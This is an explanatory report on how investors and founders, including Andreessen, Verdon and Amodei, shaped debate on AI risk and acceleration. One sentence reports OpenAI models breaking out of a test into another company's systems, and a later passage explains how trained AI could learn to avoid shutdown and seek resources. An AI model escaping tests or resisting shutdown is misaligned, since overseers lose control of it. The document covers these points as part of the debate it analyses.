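# How Venture Capitalists and Technology Founders Shaped the Public Debate on AI Risk and Acceleration

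## The people, the positions and the channels

People who build and finance artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about how fast it should develop and who, if anyone, has the right to slow it. They argue mainly about frontier models, the most capable AI systems at a given time, which a handful of companies train at enormous cost. Since 2022, several well-known venture capitalists (investors who put pooled money into young companies) and technology founders have publicly called for faster development and light regulation. Others in the industry, including the heads of some of the largest AI companies, have warned that humans could lose control of the technology and have asked governments for rules. Critics have accused both groups of arguing for their own profit.

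### The positions

Some people want AI development to stop, at least temporarily. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, published an open letter asking every lab to pause, for at least six months, the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) reports that more than 30,000 people signed it. The most serious fear behind such appeals is existential risk, the risk that AI causes human extinction or permanently and drastically reduces humanity's prospects.

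In October 2025 the institute organised another appeal, calling for a prohibition on superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms people at essentially all cognitive tasks. The signatories wanted the prohibition to last until scientists broadly agreed that the work could proceed safely and the public strongly supported it. Castanet's *Prince Harry, Meghan join call for ban on development of AI 'superintelligence'* lists signatories including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the conservative commentator Steve Bannon, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who also signed, described the appeal as a demand for adequate safety measures rather than a ban "in the usual sense".

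Pacing, a milder demand, means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up, without halting development. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei proposed three steps: outside evaluators working inside each company with an employee's access, common limits among companies in democratic countries, and an attempt at agreement with authoritarian governments. He thought a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers, and nobody could have used the extra months well. Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he still called stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he did not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

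Calls to prepare for an AI slowdown are easily confused with calls to begin one. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support work on the tools that a deliberate slowdown would need. As Shivam pointed out in *Why over 1000 AI researchers want governments ready to slow AI progress*, they wanted governments to have the means ready but did not propose slowing today's models. Yet *AI industry slowdown may be needed after security scare, leaders warn*, an agency report on the same petition in The Standard, said the employees wanted help in slowing the release of the most advanced models.

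Acceleration is the position that AI development should go faster, or at least that no new rules should slow it. Its most fervent form is effective accelerationism, or e/acc, an online movement that treats faster technological growth as a good to pursue. Business leaders usually make a plainer case. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia makes most of the chips that AI runs on, told a conference in September 2026 that AI models are complicated but ordinary software, and that making them safe is a job for engineers. He added that companies have every reason not to ship unsafe products, because they would lose customers. Under30CEO's *AI Regulation Fight Splits the Industry in Two Camps* presents his view alongside those of Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, who rejected a coordinated slowdown, and Satya Nadella of Microsoft, who thought safety worth coordinating internationally because Chinese developers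 face the same concerns.

Few accelerationists who employ lobbyists oppose all regulation of AI. In *A Roadmap for Federal AI Legislation*, Ramaswamy, McCune and Perault (2025) describe the laws that the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz would accept from Congress. They want courts to punish fraud and discrimination committed with AI, and they want Congress to give children extra protection and set a national standard for what developers disclose about their models. They would even let a federal office test whether models help with biological attacks or can evade human control. Their nine headings include no limit on how fast a company may develop a model, and they differ from Amodei on this.

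A fourth group thinks the debate over extinction distracts from harm that AI already does, such as biased decisions about jobs and credit, surveillance, and the poor treatment of workers. Researchers in this group criticized the 2023 letter almost as soon as it appeared. According to Bristow and colleagues, they see almost no chance of an AI beyond human control in the foreseeable future, if one is possible at all, and they suspect that talk of it diverts money and regulators' attention from people the industry is hurting now. Researchers on the other side reply that their critics dismiss uncontrollable AI without an argument, and that if it does arrive, fixing biased algorithms will have mattered little. They add that capabilities are growing unpredictably while nobody has a method for making an AI's goals match human ones.

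These people disagree on several separate questions, so they can't all be placed on a single scale from "stop" to "go". A researcher who studies biased algorithms may be as doubtful as Huang that AI will cause human extinction, yet want far more regulation than Amodei does. An e/acc enthusiast and a campaigner for a pause may agree that AI will soon transform the world but draw opposite conclusions. Bristow and colleagues list other questions that cut across the camps, including whether private companies are gathering undemocratic power and whether it is dangerous to publish a powerful model for anyone to download.

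The coalitions are correspondingly unusual. The endorsers of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) include the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the American Federation of Teachers, the Congress of Christian Leaders and Pause AI, which wants to pause AI development. The campaign group Ekō has gathered signatures for a similar text, *Say No To Reckless AI*, from Stop the Race to Replace Humans. That text combines a prohibition on superintelligence with concerns about jobs, childhood and the concentration of power.

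People on the same side of the debate also disagree with each other. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment warned accelerationists that their hands-off politics was failing and that they should accept guardrails before a frightened public demanded worse. In April 2026 James Pethokoukis, who writes for readers who favour growth and technology, took up this argument in *Regulate AI now—or else?*, a post in his newsletter Faster, Please!, where he acknowledged the political pressure but still made a case for keeping calm. Among those worried about AI risk, Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, called the safety standard that Anthropic holds up to its rivals "woefully inadequate".

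### The people

Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz founded Andreessen Horowitz, also known as a16z, in 2009. By early 2026 the firm managed at least $90 billion. Garry Tan runs Y Combinator, which gives very young startups a small investment and a few months of coaching in return for shares. Guillaume Verdon, a physicist with a computer-hardware startup called Extropic, helped start effective accelerationism under a pseudonym.

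David Sacks, a venture capitalist and podcast host, became President Trump's "czar" for AI and cryptocurrency. In March 2026 he also became co-chair of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST), which advises the president but sets no policy. Reporters disagreed about whether he kept the czar job. Bitcoinist's *Trump's Crypto And AI Czar David Sacks Bows Out After 130 Days* reported that it was ending, but a senior White House adviser quoted in Fox Business' *Trump names David Sacks co-chair of tech advisory council* said Sacks would "always" be the czar. The Bitcoinist article also names Andreessen as a member of the council.

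The remaining four have all worked at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. Sam Altman is its chief executive and previously ran Y Combinator. Greg Brockman, a co-founder, is its president and has become a large political donor. Amodei left to co-found Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and is OpenAI's closest rival.

Elon Musk, another co-founder of OpenAI, now controls the social network X and the AI company xAI, and his position is the hardest to classify. He signed the 2023 letter for a pause and launched xAI the same year. In September 2026 he replied to Amodei's essay, "Dario is right", though Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* also notes that xAI had raised $20 billion to speed up its own work. He then qualified this, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, by saying that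 research was unlikely to slow but companies could hold new capabilities back from the public.

### What a venture fund earns, and why time matters

A venture firm raises a fund from pension schemes, university endowments and other investors, buys shares in startups, and sells them years later. It typically takes a yearly management fee of about 2 percent of the fund, however the startups fare, and about 20 percent of the profit once the investors have their money back, though firms negotiate their own terms. The fee rewards a firm for raising large funds, which is easier when investors expect a technology to pay off soon. The share of profit rewards successful sales. The timing of those sales also matters, because investors consider a fund's yearly rate of return as well as its total gain when the firm raises its next fund.

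A hypothetical fund puts $10 million into an AI startup and sells its stake five years later for $100 million, a return of about 58 percent a year. If new rules or an agreed slowdown delay that sale by two years, the profit is still $90 million, but the annual return falls to about 39 percent. To earn 58 percent a year over seven years, the fund would have to sell its stake for about $250 million. The startup would also have to pay its staff for two more years. It might have to issue new shares, which would shrink the fund's portion, or it might run out of money and close.

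In Andreessen Horowitz's answer to this, Ramaswamy and colleagues write that the firm's funds last 10 to 20 years, and that a boom and bust in unsafe products would hurt its own investors. A fund with that horizon can wait out a two-year delay, and if customers avoid AI they do not trust, careful development could make the startup worth more. Without such a gain, though, the fund earns a lower annual rate of return because it waited.

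An investor who argues against slowing down has money at stake, which gives readers reason to check his claims but does not make them false. Huang, for example, argues that the market punishes unsafe products. His critics point out that any friction in the AI boom is expensive for Nvidia, and that is a good reason to examine his view closely. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike grounded flights around the world, although nobody accused the company of malice and it had strong commercial reasons to avoid the failure. That example weakens Huang's argument, and would do so even if he owned no shares.

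AI companies that ask for rules deserve the same treatment. They are usually accused of regulatory capture, which means bending regulation to serve the firms it ought to govern. This can happen without bribery. A large company with lawyers and safety testers can absorb a costly licensing rule that would put a ten-person startup out of business, so a strict law may shelter the large company from competition. Andreessen Horowitz, which calls startups "Little Tech", emphasizes this danger. Bristow and colleagues describe other ways that talk of extinction can benefit a company: it advertises the product as immensely powerful, attracts recruits and investors, and lets the company call for regulation of some future machine while avoiding questions about copyright or surveillance today. Altman plainly had the accusation of capture in mind in July 2026, when he said that any slowdown must not "feel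 like regulatory capture for anyone".

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, observed that Anthropic was winning the race that Amodei wanted to slow, and that it was preparing to sell shares to the public while telling investors of a possible $30 trillion market. He was willing to suppose that Amodei's concern was genuine, but asked why the industry should be allowed to police itself. Sceptics can also point out that the leading company would stay ahead if every company slowed down together, and Amodei wrote in his essay that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

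On the other hand, Anthropic promised to admit outside evaluators before any rival had agreed to, and a company that only wanted to hold back its competitors would not have needed to go first. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto Romero found that some readers of the essay took it for marketing ahead of the share sale, while others thought it far too timid. He chose to take Amodei at his word because the plan could be flawed even if the motives were sincere.

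### The channels

Most of the public debate takes place on X (called Twitter until 2023), where users write short posts that anyone can reply to or repost. X also hosts Spaces, live audio rooms where listeners can ask to speak. Substack lets writers send free or paid newsletters to subscribers. Andreessen Horowitz invested in Substack in 2019 and committed $400 million to Musk's purchase of Twitter in 2022. These investments do not give the firm control over what people write, and Mowshowitz and Pethokoukis both publish on Substack even though they disagree about nearly everything in this debate.

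Podcast guests get an hour or more with a host who is often friendly and sometimes an investor himself. Sacks, for example, is one of the four hosts of *All-In*, one of the best-known podcasts. Company heads use podcasts to float ideas before committing to a policy. Altman said on an investment podcast that his industry might have to pace itself, The Standard reported. He spoke a week after OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a test and gotten into another company's systems.

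Much of the concern about AI risk developed on two forums. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer on AI, founded LessWrong in 2009 for people who wanted to reason better, and many of them came to believe that a superintelligent machine would be the greatest danger humanity faces. In a 2013 survey of its users, a quarter said they had found the site through Yudkowsky's Harry Potter fan fiction. The EA Forum serves effective altruism, a movement whose members try to use evidence and reason to do the most good, and who often count AI among the most urgent problems. Posts on both forums are long and technical, and readers vote on them and criticize them in detail in the comments. This format suits careful argument but puts off newcomers. Silicon Valley figures, including Musk and the investor Peter Thiel, have given money to institutions close to LessWrong.

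People worried about AI risk have recently sought a much larger audience. Online video makers are leading a call for a global AI slowdown, which visitors can sign on Team Human's page *Keep Humans in Control of AI*. The video makers claim a combined total of more than 300 million subscribers, though that figure must count many viewers more than once. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, is to deliver the signatures to lawmakers in Washington and Brussels.

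Investors, founders, journalists and political operatives also talk in private, invitation-only group chats on messaging apps such as Signal and WhatsApp. The messages often delete themselves, and outsiders learn what members said only when one of them describes or leaks it.

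## How effective accelerationism began on Twitter and Substack, 2022 to 2023

Effective accelerationism began partly as a joke about effective altruism, whose name it imitates. Around the end of 2021, Guillaume Verdon, then a quantum-computing researcher at Google's parent company, Alphabet, was posting anonymously on Twitter as @BasedBeffJezos. In *Transcript for Guillaume Verdon* (Lex Fridman Podcast), he says he wanted to try out ideas he did not feel free to post under his own name. Through the account he met other pseudonymous users in Twitter Spaces, where five to twenty people talked at three or four in the morning about the meaning of life and the future of civilization. They also made fun of effective altruists and AI safety researchers. In *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca* (diyhpl.us, 2023), an informal transcript of a later Space, Verdon recalls that the group decided to "troll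 them a bit" and that a member called Zesty probably thought of the name.

In May 2022 four accounts, @BasedBeffJezos, @bayeslord, @zestular and @creatine_cycle, launched effective accelerationism (e/acc) in a newsletter. That month, Verdon announced it on Twitter as a product of the "tech Twitter schizosphere", and later admitted that the announcement was a bit of a "shitpost", a deliberately silly provocation. *Tech Strikes Back*, a sympathetic history in The New Atlantis, describes a mixed reception. Several users asked what e/acc was, and Timnit Gebru, an AI researcher who often criticizes the industry, called its supporters "absolutely bonkers". On 10 July, Jezos and bayeslord (2022) posted a fuller statement, *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, on Substack.

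The two had somewhat different motives. Verdon wanted to counter gloom. In the Space that diyhpl.us transcribed, he said talented friends had become depressed about the future after reading too much LessWrong and Yudkowsky, and he called e/acc a "memetic warfare weapon of positivity". His co-founder bayeslord worried more about political control. He cited a 2019 paper in which the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that some future invention might be so destructive that only intensive policing and global government could keep civilization stable. Bostrom was describing what stability would require in such a world, but bayeslord took it as a recommendation for a "global panopticon". It seemed to him that effective altruists such as the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried were gathering enough power to bring it closer.

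### What they took from Nick Land

The word "accelerationism" is older than effective accelerationism. From the 1990s, the British philosopher Nick Land described capitalism as a process that was remaking society and that humans could not direct. He expected it to produce artificial intelligence and dissolve the human species. Some left-wing writers hoped that intensifying capitalism would carry society beyond it. Their quarrels produced what an essay in e-flux (2025) calls "a brief age of manifestos", with anti-manifestos in reply.

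In a footnote to *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, Verdon and bayeslord credited Land with the idea that capitalism is a form of intelligence. They also adopted his belief that technology and markets together were heading for a "technocapital singularity", a point beyond which machines and capital develop faster than anyone can follow. Like him, they felt no special loyalty to the human body.

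The effective accelerationists left out the threatening side of Nick Land's accelerationism. In a Twitter Space, Amjad Masad, who runs the coding company Replit, said that on Land's view the techno-capital machine might serve an alien intelligence rather than humanity. The accelerationists taking part thought it would go on benefiting people. Marc Andreessen, another speaker, added that most earlier accelerationists had wanted to speed things up to break them, while he wanted more material progress.

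Veterans of the earlier debates thought this made the idea less interesting. Xenogothic's *Effective Accelerationism* (2023) dismisses e/acc as "a centrist accelerationism". Garry Tan, who had adopted the label, replied that e/acc was nonpartisan and had technological optimism at its core, and that he was a moderate Democrat and a centrist. The blogger found it funny that Tan had confirmed the charge. Land, however, has expressed support for the movement.

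Some adherents traced e/acc to a friendlier predecessor. Turing Church's *Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is good* connects it to the extropians, libertarian futurists who used mailing lists to discuss nanotechnology, mind uploading and space settlement. They took their name from "extropy", a word for the opposite of entropy, although e/acc built its philosophy on entropy's increase.

### The argument from physics

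Unlike Land, the founders of e/acc claimed that the process he described would be beneficial, and they looked to thermodynamics, the physics of heat and energy, for support. Free energy is energy available to do work. Entropy measures, roughly, how far energy has spread out and become unavailable for work, and the total entropy of an isolated system does not fall. A living thing keeps itself in order by taking in free energy and giving off heat, which raises the entropy of its surroundings by more than its own entropy falls.

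The physicist Jeremy England studied how lifelike behaviour might arise in matter that an outside source, such as sunlight, keeps supplying with energy. He built on a theorem that Gavin Crooks proved in the late 1990s. For a system in contact with surroundings at a fixed temperature, the theorem compares the probability of a sequence of microscopic events with the probability of the same sequence running backwards:

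P(forward) / P(backward) = e^(Q/kT)

Q is the heat the system releases, T is the temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature into energy. When Q is ten times kT, the forward sequence is about 22,000 times as likely as its reversal, so changes that release a lot of heat are hard to undo. In 2013 England used this reasoning to calculate the least heat that anything must release when it copies itself, with a dividing bacterium as his example. He later proposed dissipative adaptation, the idea that molecules under a steady supply of energy may drift into arrangements that absorb it well, because each burst of energy can push them over a barrier that they cannot easily cross back over.

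Jezos and bayeslord take this proposal much further. They claim that the universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter captures more free energy and turns it into entropy. Living things do this better than lifeless matter, and do more of it when they multiply, so on this account evolution is a special case of the same tendency. Intelligence helps an organism find new sources of energy. The founders see companies and states as larger organisms made of many people, and capitalism as a kind of intelligence because it moves resources towards the ones most useful to civilization. They conclude that people should follow the "will of the universe" by helping civilization grow and capture ever more energy. Since most free energy lies beyond Earth, that means leaving the planet, probably with minds that run on something other than biological tissue.

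The physics does not support the first step. Crooks's theorem compares a process with its reversal. To compare two different futures, a physicist would also need to know how easily matter can reach each one, and nobody can calculate that for civilizations. The founders cite a "Jarzynski-Crooks fluctuation dissipation theorem", which combines the names of three separate results. England's proposal concerns which arrangements of matter are likely to form under particular conditions, and it does not imply that a market economy or an advanced AI will prevail.

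Producing more entropy also does not necessarily make a civilization flourish. Verdon said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that human beings are far better at producing heat than a rock of similar mass, but the same is true of a forest fire. If people burned all the world's coal and oil this year, they would produce entropy much faster than by using it carefully over a century, and civilization would be worse off. The founders want more intelligence and more capable societies, not heat for its own sake, so their reason for valuing intelligence must come from something other than thermodynamics.

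The largest gap is between what the universe tends to do and what people ought to do. David Hume observed in the eighteenth century that facts alone cannot yield a moral conclusion without a moral premise. A reader who commented beneath *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* illustrated this with a doctor who declines to treat a woman's cancer because, he says, it is the will of the universe that she die and return her nitrogen and phosphorus to the soil. Everything he says about nutrient cycles may be correct, but it does not justify refusing to treat her.

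On the EA Forum, where users were collecting critiques of e/acc, one user complained that supporters answered this objection by saying it was pointless to fight the universe because humans would lose. This reply changes the subject from what is good to what is likely. It also makes the movement hard to explain, since an unstoppable process would need no campaign and regulators could not stop it. Verdon gives a better answer when he speaks of a bias towards certain futures rather than a certainty. He argues that optimism and pessimism are both "hyperstitious", a term Land's circle used for beliefs that help make themselves true. If he is right, people can affect the outcome, but they still need a reason to want growth.

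He offers one in the same interview, saying that people cooperate more when the economy is growing than when it is shrinking and they have to divide what is left. In the 2023 Space, another speaker said that for most of history people lived with starvation and death in childbirth, and that technology did more than worry to relieve these hardships. These are good arguments for growth, but they don't depend on thermodynamics. They also support growth only as long as it benefits people, so anyone who accepts them can still ask whether a particular AI system will benefit people.

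At other times the founders appeal to the total amount of intelligence in the universe, regardless of who or what has it. Jezos and bayeslord write that e/acc has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate", and Verdon describes himself as a post-humanist. They tell readers not to worry that unconscious machines will take over, because they expect conscious ones to have an evolutionary advantage, though they give no evidence for this. A defender on LessWrong called it a smear to infer that Verdon would welcome an AI that killed everyone, since he thinks a world with less consciousness is worse. But someone with that view might not mind the loss of humanity if conscious machines replaced it, an outcome that most people who worry about AI would strongly oppose.

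Another LessWrong user compared e/acc to someone who adopts a convenient measure of what he cares about, then sacrifices the thing itself for the sake of the measure. The user suspected that a committed e/acc supporter would accept the comparison but reverse it, arguing that entropy was the goal all along and that humans strayed from it when they came to want love and friendship.

### The argument from variety

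The founders' case against regulation has a stronger basis than their thermodynamics and does not depend on it. They argue in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* that a society is too complicated for any central authority to control, because officials see only part of what is happening, information decays as it passes upward, and corruption at the top spreads everywhere. Much of this resembles Friedrich Hayek's argument in the 1940s that central planners could never gather the knowledge scattered among buyers and sellers.

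Verdon and bayeslord add to this a theorem by the biologist Ronald Fisher, which links the speed of natural selection to the amount of variation in a population. Suppose half of an economy consists of firms that grow by 1 percent a year and the other half of firms that grow by 9 percent. Average growth starts at 5 percent and rises as the faster firms become a larger share of the economy, at first by about 0.16 percentage points a year. If every firm grew by exactly 5 percent, the average would not change. The founders therefore argue that regulators slow improvement when they make companies or AI models more alike. In the Space that diyhpl.us transcribed, Verdon used Covid as an example. He said that American states, which tried different policies, found a good compromise much faster than China, which imposed a single one, but he did not mention that more than a million people in the United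 States died of the disease.

The argument works best when failures are small and the survivors can learn from them. When a bad restaurant closes, its customers eat somewhere else. People who fear existential risk from AI think one failure could ruin everyone, including those who built safer systems, leaving no population for selection to improve. Verdon granted in the Space that more variety meant more potential for harm as well as gain, but he did not say how society should treat a harm it could not recover from. Fisher's theorem also doesn't explain what makes a firm successful. A company may grow quickly because it sells something useful or because other people bear the consequences of its mistakes.

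The founders of e/acc saw value in some safety work. According to The New Atlantis, bayeslord said that e/acc valued efforts to align AI with human welfare, calling them "reliability engineering", and wanted only "the apocalyptoids and the power hungry to lose". Much of the founders' disagreement with AI safety researchers is about whether competition between companies will produce safe systems without anyone in charge.

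### How it spread

Twitter users could join the movement by adding "e/acc" to their display names. The label then appeared beside every post and reply, where new readers could see it. Andreessen and Tan adopted it in 2023, as did many founders and engineers with much smaller followings. Santiago Cortés's *E/acc rising* quotes the media theorist Ruby Justice Thelot, who said the label let technology workers present themselves as doing good while sharing "a common enemy". Twitter users joked that it was "pronouns for tech people". By late 2023 the label had at least seven variants.

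The founders left their doctrine vague, though bayeslord later said this was unintentional. They were busy and did not want to write "50,000 word lesswrong rebuttals" to every objection, so they published a few principles and relied on sympathetic readers to recognise them. The vagueness gave critics less to attack and let people join for different reasons. In an informal Twitter poll, effective accelerationists were split about evenly between left and right.

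They were much clearer about their opponents. They used "doomer" and "decel", short for decelerationist, for AI safety researchers, effective altruists, cautious regulators and, at times, comfortable employees of large technology companies. Mother Jones quotes a post in which Verdon called donations to charity "a waste" because a charity, unlike a corporation, does not sustain itself and grow. He advised people to invest in startups instead.

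Verdon thought carefully about publicity. In AlphaGrowth's *e/acc explained by @BasedBeffJezos*, a machine transcript of another Space, he says that "memes are upstream of capital and technology". He meant that culture decides which technologies people buy and vote for, so engineers who ignored it would leave others to shape it. He told Forbes that he was "just a gentle Canadian" and that the intensity of his persona was "what gets algorithmically amplified". He also thought algorithms had spread his opponents' pessimism about technology in the first place. Personal impressions can't confirm either claim about algorithms, and research on X's ranking system is a better guide.

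The musician Grimes, who moves in the same circles, warned the movement's founders in a Twitter Space in March 2023 that they were "freaking people out" and might provoke the regulation they feared. Later that month the Future of Life Institute published its letter calling for a pause, which gave many technologists who had never cared about the philosophy of entropy a reason to choose a side. In November, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, who returned within days. Truthdig's *‘Effective Accelerationism’ and the Pursuit of Cosmic Utopia* notes that the media framed the affair as a fight between effective altruists and accelerationists. The dispute spread the term far beyond Twitter. In December Gina Raimondo, the US commerce secretary, warned a defence conference against the movement, which she called "effective acceleration".

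The movement was small by follower count. Verdon's account had about 50,000 followers in December 2023 by his own count, or 67,100 according to Santiago Cortés, on a platform with hundreds of millions of users. The number of followers mattered less than the investors and company heads among them. Daniel Bashir, an engineer and editor who had watched the label spread, told Santiago Cortés that the movement had grown from a small subculture into "one with a very loud voice".

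The people effective accelerationists attacked had to decide whether to answer. A detailed rebuttal might make a joke look like a serious philosophy, and would probably get a meme in return. If they stayed silent, engineers and politicians would hear only one side. Some EA Forum users thought the doctrine worth refuting and collected arguments against it. The participant who had received the reply about fighting the universe wrote scornfully that the movement presented itself as brave but was weak and defeatist. Some LessWrong contributors also engaged with the doctrine, and the most useful of them set the cosmology aside and asked whether markets make powerful technology safe. Elsewhere, critics mostly laughed at the physics. Citation Needed's *Effective obfuscation* rejects both effective altruism and effective accelerationism, arguing that they lay a "thin philosophical veneer" over Silicon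 Valley's usual impulses.

### The unmasking of Beff Jezos

On 1 December 2023, the Forbes reporter Emily Baker-White revealed that Verdon was Beff Jezos. Forbes had the National Center for Media Forensics at the University of Colorado Denver compare recordings of Verdon and Jezos, and the analysis supported the match. By Verdon's account, the reporters also searched financial filings and his private Facebook page and contacted his investors, who warned him that the story was coming. He said he then confirmed his identity because "they had me cornered".

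Forbes said the disclosure was in the public interest. Pirate Wires (2023), a publication run by Mike Solana, who also worked for Peter Thiel's venture firm Founders Fund, attacked it the next day as a "hit job" on a man with very little influence and argued that Tan and Andreessen were the real targets. Birdwatch Archive (2023) preserves a note that an X user proposed on 3 December for a post about the story. The note accused Forbes of doxing, or publishing someone's personal information without consent, and said many people consider the practice unethical. In his interview with Verdon, Lex Fridman said he had understood the word to mean revealing where a person lives, which is more dangerous than revealing a name.

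Verdon himself objected that anonymity had let readers judge his ideas without regard to his career, and that his opponents now knew "where to apply pressure". Pseudonymous writers have often made that argument, and it is strong when they criticize people who could punish them. But Verdon weakened the claim that he was too unimportant to name when he told Fridman that executives at AI companies "really cared" what his community thought of their decisions.

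Readers also had reason to want to know who he was because his company stood to gain if the AI industry grew. After leaving Alphabet, he had founded Extropic, a startup designing a new kind of hardware for generative AI, and he wrote the manifesto at around the same time. As Beff Jezos, he was telling tens of thousands of people that AI should develop without restriction and that calls for regulation might serve large companies' interests. He never had to mention his own stake, which readers would expect to know about if he were any other executive.

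Any damage Forbes did to the movement was hard to see at first. By the end of December, Verdon had given Fridman a long interview under his real name, and *Jeff Bezos and Elon Musk are shaping our future in outer space* (Mollman, 2023) had reported Beff Jezos's opinion that the two billionaires had earned the right to shape that future.

### After the label faded

Politicians and investors still used the term for a while. After Donald Trump won the November 2024 election, Mark Pincus, founder of the games company Zynga, invoked effective accelerationism in his comments on the result. In May 2025, Techdirt's *Effective Accelerationism Is Just Technological Authoritarianism With A Smile* treated e/acc as an active movement with Verdon as a leader and venture capitalists among its followers. By 2026, some observers were calling it mostly dead.

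E/acc had always been easy to leave. It had no membership list or dues, and users could delete the tag from their names without explaining themselves or changing their minds. Lobbyists could argue that regulation would hurt startups, but the doctrine's more eccentric claims, such as that the universe prefers entropy or that minds should leave their biological bodies, had little use in politics. When Andreessen Horowitz set out what it wanted from Congress in 2025, it wrote about competition and consumer harm.

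Several of the movement's practical claims survived, including that competition handles new technology better than central control, that delay means lost progress, and that large AI companies may ask for regulation to shut out rivals. But later accelerationists did not necessarily get these claims from e/acc. The economist Tyler Cowen had published *The Great Stagnation*, on slowing American progress, in 2011, and the extropians had made many of the libertarian arguments before that. Even bayeslord said in early 2023 that the beliefs were "already there in a lot of people" and that the founders had put a joke label on them.

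## Investors take up the argument, June 2023 to early 2024

Two public appeals in the spring of 2023 brought the fear of an AI catastrophe to people who had never heard of LessWrong. The investors who took up accelerationism that summer were mostly responding to those appeals.

The Future of Life Institute's pause letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), called for a "public and verifiable" halt that covered every important developer. If the companies would not agree quickly, governments were to impose a moratorium. The pause was meant to stop only the race to build ever-larger models, not AI development in general. Musk and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak signed early. Fortune (2023) found other founders among the first 1,100 names, including Emad Mostaque of Stability AI, which makes image generators, and Connor Leahy of Conjecture, another AI lab. The IET, a British engineering institution,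 also listed Jaan Tallinn, who co-founded Skype and later the Future of Life Institute.

On 30 May the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that began, "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", and compared that risk with pandemics and nuclear war. The New York Times' *AI Poses Risk of Extinction Industry Leaders Warn* (2023) reported more than 350 signatories who worked in AI. They included Hinton, Bengio and the heads of the three leading companies, Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), nobody from Meta's leadership had signed. The pause letter's proposal would have stopped OpenAI's next model, but the May statement contained no policy, so chief executives could sign it and continue training models.

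### The tag in investors' profiles

By July 2023, Business Insider was reporting on technology leaders who had "e/acc" in their Twitter profiles. On 7 September, The Irish Times (2023) named Andreessen and Garry Tan among those who had added it. Twitter keeps no public record of when users change their display names, so press reports give only the latest possible date for each addition. The New Atlantis lists others the movement attracted, including Chris Prucha, a co-founder of the software company Notion, and Ciaran Lee of Intercom, though only some of the people on its list used the tag.

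By December the tag had reached Europe, where Sifted, a news site about startups, called it the new badge for founders who had once displayed cartoon apes from the cryptocurrency boom. The movement was about 17 months older than the manifesto Andreessen had published in October, but Sifted traced the subculture to that manifesto, and many newcomers evidently discovered it through him.

### Andreessen's essay and manifesto

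On 6 June 2023, Andreessen published a 7,000-word essay on the website of his firm, a16z. Shin (2023) reported in Fortune that he wrote it because a "hysterical freakout" over AI had reached Washington. He then took the message to podcasts, including Lex Fridman's and Sam Harris's, according to AIwire's *‘AI Will Save the World’ Says Marc Andreessen* (2023). Some hosts already shared his opinion. Ben Thompson, who interviewed him for Stratechery's *An Interview with Marc Andreessen about AI and How You Change the World*, told readers he generally agreed with Andreessen but had tried to push back.

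*Why AI Will Save the World* (Andreessen, 2023) considers five fears about AI. Andreessen rejects four of them: that AI will kill everyone, ruin society with harmful speech, destroy jobs or make inequality unbearable. He accepts the fifth, that it will help bad people do bad things. On 16 October he followed the essay with *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, in which he argues less and declares more. Fortune (2023) counted 113 uses of "We believe" in its 5,200 words.

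His argument about jobs is the most conventional. Machines make goods cheaper, customers spend the savings on other things, and new employers hire the displaced workers. This describes the last two centuries fairly well, but it is less reassuring if machines can also do the new jobs. In the manifesto he appeals to comparative advantage, the principle that even someone who is better at everything gains by trading with others. Under that principle, people would still have something to sell, but they might not earn enough from it to live on.

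### Whether a machine can have goals

Andreessen calls the fear that AI will kill everyone "a profound category error". He argues that evolution shaped animals to fight for survival, whereas AI is mathematics and code that people build, own and control. In his view, AI has no goals because it is not alive, and it will not come alive "any more than your toaster will".

The researchers he is answering think an AI could be dangerous without being alive. A chess program is not alive and presumably feels no wish to win, but it protects its king and blocks its opponent's plans because its makers selected it for winning. Similarly, a system trained to carry out long tasks in the world will usually do better at them if it stays switched on and has more money or computing power, so it may learn to avoid being shut down and to seek those resources, even without an instinct for survival.

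Engineers also shape a modern model's behaviour by adjusting billions of numbers until its answers score well, rather than by writing it line by line. They cannot tell from these numbers how the model will act in unfamiliar situations. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published a rebuttal of Andreessen, and a commenter pointed out that a model has to learn grammar, logic and problem solving to predict the next word. Nobody programs these abilities in directly, and the commenter thought dangerous aims might emerge in the same way. According to the *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* entry on Kris Yotam's wiki, Andreessen responded to Patel's counterarguments by blocking him on Twitter.

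Alan Jacobs, a humanities professor who annotated a copy of the essay, noticed that Andreessen describes AI in two incompatible ways. Andreessen calls it "infinitely patient, infinitely compassionate" when he promises every child a tutor, but only code when he discusses danger. If Andreessen answers that "patient" describes how the tutor behaves and not what it feels, then "goal" can describe behaviour too, and his objection about toasters fails.

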